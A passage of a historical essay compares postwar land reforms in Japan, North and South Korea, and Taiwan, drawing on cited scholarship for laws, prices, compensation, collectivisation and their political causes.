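Later rulings dealt with the remaining arguments. In January 1954 the court held that a taking could be for public use even when the state resold the property to particular people. In another case brought by former owners, it held that the state had acquired full ownership and passed all of it on to the buyers.

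### The Agricultural Land Act and the payments of 1965

Japan's politicians acted before the judges did. On 15 July 1952, eleven weeks after the occupation ended, the government of Shigeru Yoshida, a Liberal, promulgated the Agricultural Land Act. Although the Liberals had thought a limit of five chō too radical in 1945, the act made a limit of about one chō permanent.

Article 1 of the Act declared that farmland is best owned by the people who cultivate it. Anyone buying farmland needed a permit from the prefectural governor, and a sale without one had no legal effect. The governor had to refuse if the buyer's household would not farm the land, or if the land was rented and the buyer was not the tenant, and normally had to refuse if the purchase would take the household above a ceiling (3 chō in Niigata, 1.6 in Hiroshima). People who had received land in the reform could not rent it out,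 except temporarily for reasons such as illness or public office. The ban on absentee landlords stayed, and the state could buy any rented land above the limit.

The Act was more generous to owners on price. Saitō's multiplier of 280 came from the cabinet order implementing it. But if a purchase plan had already been announced under the old law, the state could complete the purchase on the old terms, which the Supreme Court later described as clearly worse for the owner.

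The Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry did not want these rules to be permanent. Kazuhito Yamashita explains in the Tokyo Foundation's *Issues in the Farmland System* (2009) that its officials saw larger farms as the next task and expected the restrictions to hinder this. By his account, the United States and the ruling party overrode them because they wanted to keep the countryside conservative. Yamashita wrote this more than fifty years later, while campaigning to abolish the Act, but the ruling party's reluctance to loosen the Act in the 1960s suggests he is right about the party's motives.

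After losing in court, the landlords took their case to politicians. The National Archives of Japan's *Records of Agricultural Land Purchase Stipends* show that in April 1963 the prime minister's office set up a division to investigate the question. A 1965 law granted former owners "stipends", which the state paid in treasury bonds. The files run to 1976 and include complaints from rejected applicants. Twenty years after the war, former landlords clearly still had enough political influence to get money from the state, and the payments probably made it easier for them to accept the loss of the land.

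The Act originally let some former owners buy back land that the state had taken but no longer needed, at the price the state had paid. That price became a bargain as cities spread and land values soared. The government later changed it to 70 percent of market value, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1978.

### Why other occupation reforms did not last

In 1947, as the Cold War took hold, American officials began to care more about making Japan a strong ally than about reforming it. Historians call this change the "reverse course".

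It weakened two other large reforms. MacArthur had planned to break up 325 companies to end the power of the zaibatsu, the family-owned business groups that dominated Japanese industry, but the occupation dissolved only 11. Parts of the old groups later regrouped as looser associations. SCAP had also encouraged workers to form unions, but MacArthur banned a general strike planned for 1 February 1947, and SCAP later took away public employees' right to strike. In 1950, with SCAP's encouragement, Japanese officials and employers dismissed tens of thousands of communists and other leftists.

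Land reform sped up during the same years. According to Takeuchi's *Agricultural Problems of Japan in the Postwar Period* (1961), the state first bought land in March 1947, a few weeks after MacArthur banned the strike. In February 1948 SCAP ordered the government to hurry.

The reform may have lasted partly because so many people gained from it. The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries counts 4.75 million tenant farmers who bought land, while a little over 2 million landowning families had property at stake (Amati and Parker 2006, *Post war land reform and the impact on planning in Japan*). A government that wanted rural votes could hardly take the land back. But votes did not protect union members in 1947 or 1950, and most tenants did not yet own their land when American policy changed.

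The speed of the transfer doesn't explain why the Americans let it continue either. The state had still not resold most of the land in early 1948, so SCAP could have stopped the programme almost as easily as it dropped the plan for the 325 companies. Unlike the break-up of the zaibatsu, the land reform had become much harder to reverse by 1952. The government would have had to rewrite millions of entries in the land registers and take fields from families who had mostly paid in full.

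American interests fit all three cases better. Breaking up companies threatened to slow the recovery, and strong unions helped the left. Land reform did little harm to industry, and Yamashita notes that the rural socialist movement, which had grown by defending tenants, quickly faded as they became owners, though how far owning land changed their votes is a separate question. American support probably sustained the reform until 1950. After that, the new owners' votes and the difficulty of reversing it were enough to protect it. Three reforms are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest that an outside power's first intentions are a poor guide to which of its reforms will last. A reform's beneficiaries also need enough time to become hard to dislodge before the outside power's interests change.

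### The Tokyo green belt

The new owners could also stop the state from restricting what they did with their land. A city planning law of 1946 created a green belt around Tokyo, where new building could cover no more than 10 percent of a plot. Amati and Parker report that the belt shrank from 14,016 hectares in 1948 to 9,871 in 1955. Large landowners lobbied against it, as did smallholders through their farming associations.

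The government tried again in the late 1950s with a wider "suburban belt", but offered owners no compensation. Sixteen towns and villages west of Tokyo formed an association to oppose the plan and demonstrated in a park in the city centre. Some farmers obtained permission to build on 20 to 30 percent of their land, which scattered houses across the belt. The government abandoned the plan in 1965.

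Amati and Parker trace this failure partly to the land reform. It increased the number of owners who could object, and it removed the tenants, who would have had reason to resist building on the fields they depended on for a living. They also blame Article 29 of the constitution. An early American draft had given the state ultimate title to all land, but at Yoshida's insistence the final text made the right to own property "inviolable". The landlords gained little from this wording, but it strengthened the small owners who replaced them.

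The paper presents its conclusion as tentative, and other causes mattered too. The central government wanted Tokyo to grow and built a new town inside the belt. Landowners anywhere would probably have fought a building ban without compensation, but the reform had created far more of them, many of whom were voters the ruling party needed.

### Small farms

Japan's farms were about as small after the reform as before it. Takeuchi put the average farm in the late 1950s at slightly more than 0.8 hectares, with 66 percent of farm households working less than one hectare. Most could not live on that, and the share of households with income from other work rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 65 percent in 1955. Takeuchi described the new owners as politically conservative and deeply attached to their land, and thought that their small plots were holding back mechanisation.

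The Act of 1952 made it hard for the better farmers to expand. They could not buy land beyond the ceiling or rent the land that their neighbours had received in the reform. Owners could legally let other land, but the Act protected sitting tenants so strongly that many stopped, fearing they would never get it back. Near the towns, farmers hoped to sell their fields for housing, and prices rose far above what a buyer could earn back by farming.

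The government spent decades trying to loosen these rules:

- In 1961 a new basic law for agriculture made larger farms an official aim but left the Act mostly alone.
- After 1964 the ministry twice sent the Diet a bill for a public corporation that would buy, sell and lease land to help farmers expand. The Socialists said it would abandon poor farmers, the farm cooperatives would not cooperate, and the ruling party had little enthusiasm for it. Both attempts failed.
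- In 1970 the Diet relaxed the limits on owning rented land and abolished rent control.
- In 1975 it created leases that ended automatically on an agreed date, so that owners could be sure of getting their land back.
- In 2009 it dropped ownership by the cultivator as the Act's guiding principle and let ordinary companies lease farmland.

The early changes achieved little. The government wanted small part-time farmers to leave the land, but Uchtmann, Osborn and Maloney (1987), in *Japanese Agriculture*, found that repeated laws had eased short-term crises without restructuring farming. By 2005 the 1975 system covered only 160,000 hectares, and the average farm had grown from 1.1 hectares in 1990 to 1.3. Yamashita compares this with France, where farms had grown from 17 hectares to 52 under a policy that reserved support for full-time farmers. *The Puzzle of Small Farming in Japan* (2011)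 estimates that nearly three-quarters of Japan's farmland was in farms well below the optimal size.

The ownership rules were probably not the main obstacle to larger farms, since farms grew slowly even after the Diet relaxed them. Yamashita's own evidence suggests that other causes were at least as important. High official rice prices kept part-time farming worthwhile, weak zoning let owners wait to sell to developers, and heirs lost an inheritance tax break if they rented the land to another farmer. Japan lost 2.5 million hectares of farmland in fifty years, more than the reform had transferred. Owners converted about half of the lost land to housing and industry and abandoned the rest. The land reform contributed to all this mostly through politics, because it created millions of small owners whom the ruling party did not want to offend.

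Farms have grown faster recently, as elderly owners retire and lease their fields to neighbours. The average farm was between three and four hectares in the farm censuses of 2020 and 2025. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 1.3 hectares of 2005, because the two censuses count farm businesses and leave out many of the smallest plots.

In the spring of 2025, rice in Japanese supermarkets cost about twice as much as it had a year earlier. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had called the farmland system the biggest problem in Japanese agriculture when he was agriculture minister in 2008. That August, he announced that the government would encourage farmers to grow more rice, after decades of paying them to grow less. Supporters hoped that larger farms would expand and bring costs down, while many farmers and their cooperatives feared a collapse in prices. Ishiba left office in October,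 and the next government went back to matching production to expected demand for the 2026 crop.

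## Korea: two occupations and two land reforms

Farmers in northern Korea became owners before Japan's tenants did and paid nothing for their land, but by August 1958 all of them had lost it to collective farms.

The Soviet Union and the United States divided Korea along the 38th parallel when Japan surrendered, with Soviet troops occupying the north and American troops the south. Both armies faced demands for land from tenant farmers, who far outnumbered those who owned the land they farmed.

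### Three weeks in the north

The Soviet command wanted a friendly Korean government and had to give ordinary people a reason to support it. Lee (1963), in *Land Reform, Collectivisation and the Peasants in North Korea*, argues that land reform mainly served to win this support. Nearly three-quarters of northerners lived by farming. According to Kim Il-sung, whom the Soviets had chosen to lead the north, 6.8 percent of farmers held 54 percent of the land. On 5 March 1946 the provisional government in Pyongyang issued a land law, officially at the request of a peasants' federation.

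The law took all land owned by Japanese, "national traitors" and absentee landlords, and all land that its owner regularly rented out. It also covered landlords and religious bodies with more than five chungbo. None of them received payment. The state cancelled peasants' debts to landlords and took the landlords' animals, machinery and houses. The new owners could not sell, rent out or mortgage what they received.

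In all, the state took 1,000,325 chungbo and gave 981,390 of it to 724,522 families, or about 1.35 chungbo each. Korean landlords lost 863,000 chungbo and Japanese owners only 101,000, so the reform did much more than seize colonial property. Daily NK, a Seoul news site that covers the north, reports that it took three weeks. Some 11,500 farming committees carried out the reform, backed by 210,000 young farmers in "self-defence forces". Japan's committees needed about three years for roughly twice the area, but they also had to price and register every parcel.

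Lee draws on *The Heirs of Cain*, a novel by Hwang Sun-won, who escaped to the south in May 1946, to describe what happened inside the villages. In the novel, party workers from Pyongyang first hinted that it was unwise to be seen with a landlord. They often put the landlords' former foremen in charge of the peasant committees, because these men knew the village and needed to make up for their past. Many tenants thought that taking land without paying for it was robbery, but they changed their minds once they saw that the landlords would lose it anyway. The party workers took the largest holdings first, so smaller landlords hoped to be spared and had a reason not to join forces.

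A refugee's novel helps to explain why the reform caused so little bloodshed compared with China's, but it can't show how typical its account is. Landlords could also leave for the south. A United Nations commission estimated that 1.1 million people from the north were living there by the end of 1947, though many must have left for other reasons.

### How the northern owners lost their land

In June 1946 the northern government replaced the old land taxes with a tax of 25 percent of the harvest and promised that farmers could sell the rest freely. A year later it raised the rate on paddy to 27 percent and lowered the rate on dry fields to 23 percent. This was a large improvement for tenants who had been handing over half their crop or more.

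The promise of free sale did not hold for long. *Conditions of Agricultural Production in North Korea in 1946-49* (Kimura 1996) uses internal party and government papers that the American army captured during the Korean War, many of them from Inje, a mountainous county just north of the parallel. In 1947 the province told Inje to produce two and a half times as much coarse grain as it had harvested the year before. The plan was based on 7,773 chungbo of dry fields, but local officials had surveyed only 4,852 and complained that they could not work out each farmer's share. The province later lowered the target. By then the county had put 23,272 of its roughly 33,000 people into production groups for ploughing, transplanting and other work.

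The state also bought grain, supposedly from willing sellers. In December 1946 the government admitted that officials were assigning a quota to each household, called this a serious error, and disclosed that a month of buying had brought in 8 percent of the planned amount. Kimura's detailed evidence is mostly from one province, but he thinks the rest of the north was similar because Pyongyang controlled policy so closely. An official count for 1946 supports this view, since membership of production groups across the north equalled 78 percent of all households.

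Some farmers were probably worse off after the reform. About a quarter of northern farmers already owned all their land in 1942. These families gained no land in 1946 and now owed a quarter of their crop in tax. Kimura calculates that in the late 1930s taxes on farming never exceeded 18 percent of output, and large landlords paid much of that.

The Korean War destroyed villages, killed many conscripted farmers and sent others south. Grain output in 1953 was 13 percent below its 1948 level. According to Lee, the government then took the land back into cooperatives because it was short of food, needed farm workers for industry, and believed that peasants who owned land would think like small capitalists. Kim Il-sung had also complained in December 1950 that some northerners had helped the enemy during the brief southern occupation, which suggests that four years of owning land had not made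 every farmer loyal.

After a trial period, the party ordered full collectivization in November 1954. The cooperatives included 49 percent of farmers by December 1955, nearly 96 percent by December 1957, and all of them by August 1958. Two months later the party merged the 13,309 cooperatives into 3,843, with an average of 300 households and 500 chungbo each. Members worked in brigades and received a share of the year's produce and cash based on the days they had worked. They kept garden plots, fruit trees and some animals. Officials acknowledged in a booklet that organisers had used "various unfair methods" on reluctant farmers. According to UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, the North's land law makes all land the property of the state and cooperatives and bans anyone from buying or selling it.

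The 1946 law had given farmers land but no way to stop the state from taking it, since they had no independent court to appeal to and could not vote the government out. The state had taken a million chungbo from landlords in three weeks, and it used the same power to take that land from their former tenants with little difficulty.

### The occupier as landlord

The Americans arrived in the south on 8 September 1945 with little idea of how to govern it. Jinwung Kim (2007), in *A Policy of Amateurism*, notes that the United States had trained about two thousand officers to administer Japan and none to administer Korea. Some historians think the Americans were better prepared, because they had a detailed intelligence study of the country, but their first economic decisions do not suggest they had learned much from it.

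On 5 October the US military government limited farm rents to a third of the crop. Landlords could no longer end leases unilaterally, and military courts could punish violations. The same day, the government abolished all controls on the sale of rice. Landlords, officials and merchants hoarded rice or smuggled it to Japan, and the cities ran short despite a good harvest. In January 1946 the Americans reinstated compulsory rice collection, much as the Japanese had practised it.

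The military government also became the largest landlord in southern Korea when it took over all Japanese property, private as well as public, in December 1945. Park (2013), in *Land Reform in Korea*, cites a Korean scholar's view that this broke the Hague Convention, which forbids an occupying army to confiscate private property. From February 1946 a new body, the New Korea Company, managed the 13 percent of southern farmland that had belonged to Japanese owners. It collected rent in grain, and was very effective because it threatened to evict tenants who did not deliver. Although the military government wanted to end landlordism, it obtained a third of its rice through the company and relied on that rice to help feed the cities.

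Arthur Bunce, an Iowa State College economist who advised the American commander, drew up the first American plan for selling this land in 1946. *The "Bunce Plan" and the Aborted Land Reform of 1946* (Jung 2021) examines why the plan was never carried out when demand for land was so high. Park describes the divisions it would have faced. Left-wing parties wanted the state to give land away, while the Korean Democratic Party, which represented landlords, at first opposed any confiscation. After the northern law, the party accepted reform in principle, provided that the state paid for the land, but then worked to delay it.

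In 1947 American and Korean officials drafted a much broader bill. The state would buy rented land from Korean landlords as well and sell it to tenants, up to two chungbo per household. The price would be three times the average yearly crop, payable over 15 years. Members of the interim legislature, where landlords and conservatives were strong, revised the bill four times and then argued that such a large measure should wait for an independent Korean government. The bill had failed by January 1948.

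The military government then sold the land it already controlled. On 22 March 1948 it dissolved the New Korea Company and offered the fields to the tenants who worked them, under the two-chungbo limit. Buyers received title at once, but could not freely sell, lease or mortgage the land until they had paid. The sale transferred 245,554 chungbo, 91 percent of the company's farmland. Shin gives the number of buyers as 554,067 in one place and 727,632 in another, so the average purchase was between about 0.34 and 0.44 chungbo.

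### A reply to the north, or a full reform cut short

The 1948 sale is usually seen as a hasty and partial answer to communist promises. It came two years after the northern law, covered less than a third of rented land, and took no land from Korean landlords. It also came seven weeks before the election of 10 May, which created a separate southern state, and Park thinks the Americans wanted farmers' support for that vote. The military government had reason to worry, because 77 percent of people in one of its own surveys favoured socialism or communism.

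Inhan Kim (2016), in *Land reform in South Korea under the U.S. military occupation, 1945–1948*, disputes this. He argues that the Americans seriously intended to give tenants the land they farmed, both to stop communism and to prepare the country for democracy. Strong communist activity prevented this at first, and later conservatives refused to give way. In a companion article, *Security trumps ideology* (2016), he explains the difference from Japan. Nobody threatened the occupation there, so its officials could act against the landlords. In Korea, officials needed landed conservatives as partners against the communists, and those conservatives became strong enough to block reform.

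The 1947 bill is good evidence for his view, since a government that wanted only a gesture would hardly have spent months on a plan to buy out every Korean landlord. The rent limit is further evidence, because it came five months before the northern law. But the Americans could have imposed the full reform by ordinance and chose not to. They had seized all Japanese property that way, and they sold the New Korea Company's land by ordinance after the legislature failed to act. In Tokyo, MacArthur's headquarters had pushed a stronger law through a reluctant Diet. The Americans in Seoul probably wanted a full reform, but a reliable anti-communist government mattered more to them.

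### The Assembly's bargain

The Republic of Korea was founded on 15 August 1948, with Syngman Rhee as president and a constitution that called for land reform. Landlords could no longer hope to prevent reform, so the debate turned to the price of the land. Every draft of the reform law set this price in crops, as a percentage of the land's average yearly yield. The table uses figures from Shin and Park, and its last column shows the farmer's price divided by the number of instalments.

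| Proposal | Limit per household | Landlord receives | Farmer pays | Farmer's yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture ministry, November 1948 | 2 chungbo | 150% over 10 years | 120% over 6 years | 20% |
| Planning office, January 1949 | 3 chungbo | 200% over 10 years | 200% over 10 years | 20% |
| Assembly's industry committee, March 1949 | 3 chungbo | 300% over 10 years | 300% over 10 years | 30% |
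| Vote of the Assembly, April 1949 | 3 chungbo | 150% over 5 years | 125% over 5 years | 25% |
| Industry committee, January 1950 | unchanged | 240% over 8 years | 240% over 8 years | 30% |
| Final law, March 1950 | 3 chungbo | 150% over 5 years | 150% over 5 years | 30% |

The ministry's draft came from a progressive minister, Cho Bong-am. A member of the Korean Democratic Party ran the planning office, and the party's influence in the Assembly shaped the much higher price the committee proposed. Younger independents and farmers' associations protested. The full Assembly then voted 80 to 3 to cut the price paid to landlords to 150 percent, but a two-chungbo limit failed with only 51 votes.

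Rhee's government objected to the gap between the two prices, because it had no money to pay landlords more than farmers paid in. The Assembly refused to raise the farmers' price, and the Land Reform Act took effect in June 1949 with the gap unresolved. In early 1950 the industry committee tried again for a higher price and lost. The Assembly finally accepted the government's solution of charging farmers 150 percent, the same as landlords were to receive. This was half the total that the Assembly's committee had first proposed, but farmers also had half as long to pay, so their yearly instalment was the same.

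Inhan Kim credits the American sale with setting guidelines for South Korea's later land reform, including plot sizes, prices and payment schedules. The drafts support his claim better than the law does. The ministry proposed the American limit of two chungbo, and the committee proposed the American price of three times the annual crop, but the Assembly adopted neither. The law did keep the American method, in which the state acted as intermediary between landlord and tenant, and the farmer already working the land had first claim to it and paid in yearly instalments of grain.

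On paper the Act was harsher to landlords than the Japanese law. A resident landlord in Japan could keep renting out about one chō. In Korea the state could take any field that its owner did not farm, and any land beyond three chungbo that he farmed himself. The Act also prohibited new leases on all farmland, including land that owner-cultivators already held before the reform.

But the exemptions were generous. They covered orchards, newly reclaimed land, and land that schools and religious or welfare institutions farmed themselves. A family could also keep 0.2 chungbo for the upkeep of each ancestral tomb. According to Shin, landlords moved fields into school foundations and invented graves. Local land committees were supposed to stop this. Park describes them as impartial mediators with equal numbers of farmers and landlords, but Shin says local magnates dominated them. Shin's account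 fits the results better, because much of the land the government expected to transfer never reached the programme.

### The sales that came first

Landlords could more simply avoid the reform by selling their land before the state could buy it. The Act of 1949 was meant to forbid this, but its text dated the ban from the day the Assembly passed the law. The government pointed out that a Korean law takes effect only when the president promulgates it, and declared the clause unenforceable. The Assembly did not correct the wording until February 1950. Park cannot say whether the error was an accident. Meanwhile, landlords pressed tenants to buy at more than the Act's price, for cash or on credit.

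Shin's figures suggest how much land was sold privately. Tenants farmed 1,470,000 chungbo of rented land in December 1945 and 831,000 in June 1949, a fall of 639,000. Shin seems to count the fields that the Americans sold in 1948 as still rented in June 1949, since he includes them when calculating what share of the 831,000 the reform transferred. If so, private sales probably account for most of the fall and moved more land than both official programmes together. If the June figure excludes those fields, other causes account for just under 400,000 chungbo of the fall, which is still more than the state bought under the Act.

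Either way, sales made in anticipation of the law redistributed an amount of land comparable to that redistributed under the law itself. Tenants who bought early became owners on worse terms than the law would have given them, while the landlords got a better price and many avoided payment in government bonds.

### What a tenant paid

The table is for a field that yields 100 sacks of grain in an average year. Shin puts the usual rent before 1945 at 55 to 60 percent of the crop, although his figures for 1930 start at 50 percent. The other rows follow from the legal terms.

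| Terms | Sacks per year | For how long | Sacks over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent before 1945 | 55 to 60 | no end | 825 to 900 |
| Rent limit of October 1945 | 33 at most | no end | about 500 |
| American sale of 1948 | 20 | 15 years | 300 |
| Land Reform Act as amended in 1950 | 30 | 5 years | 150 |

Park's text gives the 1948 price as three years' crops, but a table in the same book gives one and a half. The higher figure must be right, because Shin reports that the republic later reduced the price for the 1948 buyers to match its own law, and a price of one and a half crops would have needed no reduction.

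A tenant under the 1950 terms therefore paid slightly less each year than the legal maximum rent, and after five years he owned the field. The American terms set lower annual payments but a total twice as high. Because the instalment was a fixed quantity of grain, a farmer had to give up a larger share of a poor harvest.

Taxes removed most of the immediate gain. The government charged farmers a progressive land income tax, which Shin puts at 23 percent of the harvest for a farm of one chungbo. During the war, local authorities added more than fifty other levies, worth about another 10 percent. Together with the instalment, these took about 63 percent of the harvest, more than the old rent. This comparison slightly overstates the increase, since many tenants had paid taxes on top of their rent before 1945. But for the first few years, many of the new owners probably had little more left to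 eat than before.

### How much the south had done before the war

The government began carrying out the amended Act on 10 April 1950, and the northern army invaded on 25 June. Accounts differ on how much land had changed hands by then. Shin writes that the war broke out immediately after the redistribution. Hahn (2020), in *Reclaimed Areas and Newly Liberated Areas*, likewise dates the southern reform in the border districts to the spring of 1950. But in Park's chronology, the state did not finish distributing land until February 1952.

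The date of the southern reform matters because it affects whether farmers there already had land of their own to defend when northern troops offered them more. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as carrying out the reform. Officials finished the slowest preparatory work, a survey of every farm, in December 1949 and identified 601,049 chungbo to buy. The Act did not require the state to acquire the land in a separate step, so a field passed from landlord to tenant once officials had put it on the final list. Many farmers could therefore have learned which fields were theirs by June 1950. Payments had hardly started. The government was supposed to issue the landlords' bonds by 31 May but extended the deadline for claims, and general payments to landlords began only in March 1951. Most likely, the south had decided by the time of the invasion who would own much of the land, but almost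 nobody had yet paid or received anything for it.

### The north's reform in the south

The northern government ordered preparations for its own land reform in the south in May 1949, more than a year before the invasion. On 4 July 1950, within a week of taking Seoul, it ordered the reform in the occupied areas. Hahn notes that the order recognised some results of the southern reform, which suggests that northern officials did not want to take fields from farmers who had just received them. When southern and United Nations forces returned that autumn, they treated the northern redistribution as void.

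Near the 38th parallel, land ownership changed as the front moved back and forth. The area around Kaesong, south of the parallel, went through the American sale of 1948, the southern reform of spring 1950, the northern reform that summer and a return to southern rule in the autumn. The north then recaptured the area and surveyed the land again in 1951. It recognized owners who could prove their claim, but where an owner had fled, it gave farmers only the right to cultivate. Later in the decade, it collectivized all the land.

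Inje, where Kimura's farmers had struggled with their grain targets, lay north of the parallel, but the south held it when the fighting stopped. Families there and in neighbouring counties had received land free in 1946. South Korea did not recognise that reform, and the United Nations command, which governed the area until November 1954, granted only temporary rights to farm. By then the population of these districts had fallen from 598,000 to 177,000. In April 1958 the government in Seoul applied its own Act there, and by Park's count 8,254 families received 3,783 chungbo. They had to pay for the land, and some were presumably paying for fields that the north had given them.

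### Inflation and the land bonds

Japan's landlords lost their money because the government fixed the price of their land in yen and the yen collapsed. South Korea avoided this mistake by stating the debt on each land bond as a quantity of grain. The government was to pay a fifth of it each year in cash, at that year's official grain price.

This arrangement protected landlords less than it should have. Between 1950 and 1954 the cash due on one year's instalment rose almost nineteenfold. The government paid 95 percent of what it owed for 1950, 98 percent for 1951 and 67 percent for 1952, and then practically stopped. By the end of 1954 landlords had received 28 percent of the money due. This figure exaggerates the shortfall because the missed instalments were the largest in cash terms. If each instalment represented the same amount of grain, landlords had received slightly more than half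 of what they were owed, measured in grain.

Park gives two reasons for the delay. Farmers were behind with their own payments, and the government was holding back cash so as not to feed wartime inflation. The landlords' losses were thus partly a deliberate economic policy, as they had been in Japan. SaKong and Koh (2010), in *The Korean Economy Six Decades of Growth and Development*, add that the legal price had been well below the market price to begin with. For the largest owners the state also made deductions, which rose in steps to 47 percent of any amount above 10,000 suk. (A suk of rice is 144 kilograms.)

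Of the 169,803 landlords with compensation claims, 82 percent were owed less than 50 suk in total, or about seven tonnes of rice over five years. Few could afford to wait for payment, because they had lived on rent and now depended on their bonds. Shin reports that most landlords sold their bonds to brokers for between 30 and 60 percent of face value, although a few large owners used theirs to buy former Japanese factories.

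Korean tenants owed one and a half harvests for their land however far the currency fell, whereas inflation meant that Japanese tenants, whose price was fixed in yen, paid almost nothing. When the last instalment came due in 1954, Korean farmers still owed 43 percent of the price, and they took about nine more years to pay nearly all of it. The new owners kept their land in both countries, which suggests that the reform's survival did not depend on tenants paying very little.

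### What the southern reforms transferred

| | Area | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Former Japanese land, sold from 1948 | 245,554 chungbo | 727,632 households |
| Land bought from Korean owners under the Act | 331,766 chungbo | 918,548 households |
| Total | 577,320 chungbo | 1,646,180 households |

These are Shin's totals, from agriculture ministry records. The number of households must include many families twice, once for each kind of land, since the south had only about 2.5 million farm households. A later count by the national federation of farm cooperatives gives 470,022 chungbo because it leaves out land the south lost in the war.

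The two programmes together transferred 39 percent of the land that tenants had rented at the end of 1945, and 69 percent of what they still rented in June 1949. The north had transferred far more land, to fewer than half as many recipients. Farms in the south also became slightly smaller, with the share of farm households working less than one chungbo rising from about 75 percent in 1947 to 79 percent in 1953. As in Japan, the reform mostly gave people the fields they were already farming.

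Korea's reform was only a partial success under the Act itself, because exemptions and evasion were widespread, but its overall effect on landlords was nearly complete. They had sold much of their land under threat of the law, the state had taken much of the rest, and inflation and war wiped out most of the value of what they received for it. Shin concludes that absentee landlordism disappeared as an institution, although some illegal tenancy survived.

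### Tenant farming and the constitution

In 1962, South Korea put the Act's ban on tenancy into its constitution. That made the rule much harder to repeal than Japan's Agricultural Land Act, which the Diet could loosen by an ordinary vote. SaKong and Koh think the limits on holdings, like Japan's, held back large farms and contributed to slow productivity growth.

The 1980 constitution kept the ban but allowed legislation to permit leases that raised productivity or made rational use of the land. Article 121 of the present constitution, adopted in 1987, requires the state to pursue the principle that farmland belongs to those who farm it. It prohibits tenant farming but allows legislation to permit leasing for the same two purposes or in unavoidable circumstances. Korean law distinguishes *sojak*, the old tenancy, which is forbidden, from *imdaecha*, an ordinary lease, which can be legal.

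The exception has become important in practice. The Farmland Act, which replaced the Land Reform Act in 1996, lets retired farmers and people who have inherited fields rent them out under certain conditions, and lets a public farmland bank arrange leases. Renting has become common again as farmers have aged and their heirs have moved to the cities. The tenant is now often a larger farmer who rents from several elderly or absent owners. The constitution still forbids the kind of tenancy his grandparents would have known.

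## Taiwan: a government in exile takes land from local landlords

In 1949 the KMT government and about a million soldiers and refugees moved to Taiwan, which the KMT had ruled for only four years. The Communists had won over much of the mainland's countryside by promising land, and Kim and Wang write that KMT leaders recognised this as a main cause of their defeat.

Many Taiwanese already had reason to hate the new rulers. On 28 February 1947 KMT troops fired into a crowd and killed several people. Taiwanese across the island rose up and took over the towns, and reinforcements from the mainland killed thousands of them. The party governed under martial law from 1949 until 1987. Townspeople had led the uprising, so the KMT looked to the villages for support.

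### Why the KMT wanted land reform

On 1 February 1951 Chiang Kai-shek, the KMT's leader, told senior party members to study the Communists' methods and give them "a taste of their own medicine" (Chiang et al.).

Few of the people who ran the KMT government owned land in Taiwan. Hsieh Sen-chung, an economist, later argued that the reform worked because one group held the power and another held the land. Governments in Latin America and Southeast Asia sent experts to study Taiwan's methods, he said, but could not copy them without that separation. Liao and Chu (2015), in *A Middle-of-the-Road Land Reform*, quote this view and find it incomplete. Being outsiders made reform easier for the KMT but did not give it a reason to try. The Japanese had also been outsiders and had kept the local landlords in place for fifty years, but unlike the KMT, they did not face a rival that was giving land away.

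The idea of land reform also predated the KMT's defeat on the mainland. Sun Yat-sen, the party's founder, had taught that every farmer should own the fields he tilled. The KMT passed a land law on the mainland, but even Taiwan Today, the Taiwanese government's news site, acknowledges that most of it was never put into effect. In the early 1940s General Chen Cheng cut farm rents in the province of Hubei. The site reports that the policy changed after he left for another command in 1943.

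### The rent cap of 1949

Chen Cheng became governor of Taiwan in January 1949 and soon announced a similar rent cut. It took a quarter off the customary rent of half the crop, which set the legal maximum at 37.5 percent of the crop.

Chen Cheng began the reform in April, while the provincial assembly, most of whose members were landlords, was in recess. He dined every week with the nine members who remained on duty and told them that a mild reform was better than what the Communists did to landlords. He also ordered county officials to punish anyone who disobeyed. When the assembly met again in June, the new leases were nearly complete.

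The government hurried because it feared that communist agents would organise the tenants first. The interior minister later told the legislature that some agents who had changed sides said their party had ordered them to help the rent campaign, because it did not believe the KMT could carry out such a reform. When the campaign succeeded, they said, they could no longer organise the farmers. Their account is weak evidence because former agents had good reason to flatter the government.

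The cap applied to a standard yield that officials had fixed in advance for each of 26 grades of land. According to Taiwan Today, this yield did not depend on the actual harvest. On a field with a standard yield of 100 sacks, the maximum rent was 37.5 sacks, which was 31 percent of a 120-sack harvest but 47 percent of an 80-sack harvest. A local committee could recommend a reduction after a natural disaster. Leases had to be in writing and last at least six years, and landlords could no longer collect rent in advance.

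Wen's thesis *Land Reform in Taiwan*, which relies on official statistics, reports that 296,043 families signed new leases in 1949. They made up 44.5 percent of farm families and rented 264,514 chia. Inspectors who visited the villages that summer found 34,867 irregularities. In 40 percent of these, the landlord and tenant had not signed a lease.

Some landlords then cancelled leases or forced tenants to give up their land. In May 1951 the legislature wrote the cap into law, with criminal penalties. Chen Cheng had proposed this partly because he remembered Hubei and wanted the policy to survive his departure. From 1952 elected committees handled disputes, and tenants held at least as many seats on them as landlords and owner-cultivators combined.

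The cap also made rented land much less valuable. In Taitung county, a chia of ninth-grade paddy cost 18,600 kilograms of unhulled rice in 1948 and 9,000 in 1950. Landlords became keen to sell, and between 1949 and 1953 they sold 35,522 chia to 66,328 tenant families.

### The sale of public land

By Wen's figures, the state had taken over 181,490 chia from the Japanese. The KMT merged the sugar companies into the Taiwan Sugar Corporation, which held 102,377 chia of this land. It farmed more than half of this itself and rented out the rest.

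The government sold a little public land in 1948 and began selling in earnest in 1951. It set the price at 2.5 times the standard yearly crop, and buyers paid in kind in twenty half-yearly instalments.

For a field that yielded 100 sacks a year, the price was 250 sacks. The buyer paid 25 sacks a year, or 25 percent of the crop, in two instalments of 12.5 sacks. This was two-thirds of the capped rent on private land. Tenants on public land had already been paying rent at this rate, so they could become owners in ten years without paying more each year, apart from the land tax. The rules limited the instalments and the tax together to 37.5 percent of the crop.

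| Terms | Sacks per year | For how long | Sacks over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rent in 1948 | 57 | no end | 568 |
| Capped rent from 1949 | 37.5 | no end | 375 |
| Public land from 1951 | 25 | 10 years | 250 |
| Private land under the 1953 law, with interest | about 30 | 10 years | about 300 |

The price was set in crops, so inflation could not wipe it out as it had in Japan. Buyers paid less each year than Korean tenants did under the 1950 law, but for twice as long.

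By 1958, 139,688 households had bought land in this way. Kim and Wang's totals imply that these households received about 71,700 chia. Two-thirds of the buyers up to 1952 got less than half a chia each, although on average they farmed more than a chia in all. Sales continued slowly for years, and Taiwan Today puts the total by 1975 at more than 139,000 hectares.

### The law of 1953

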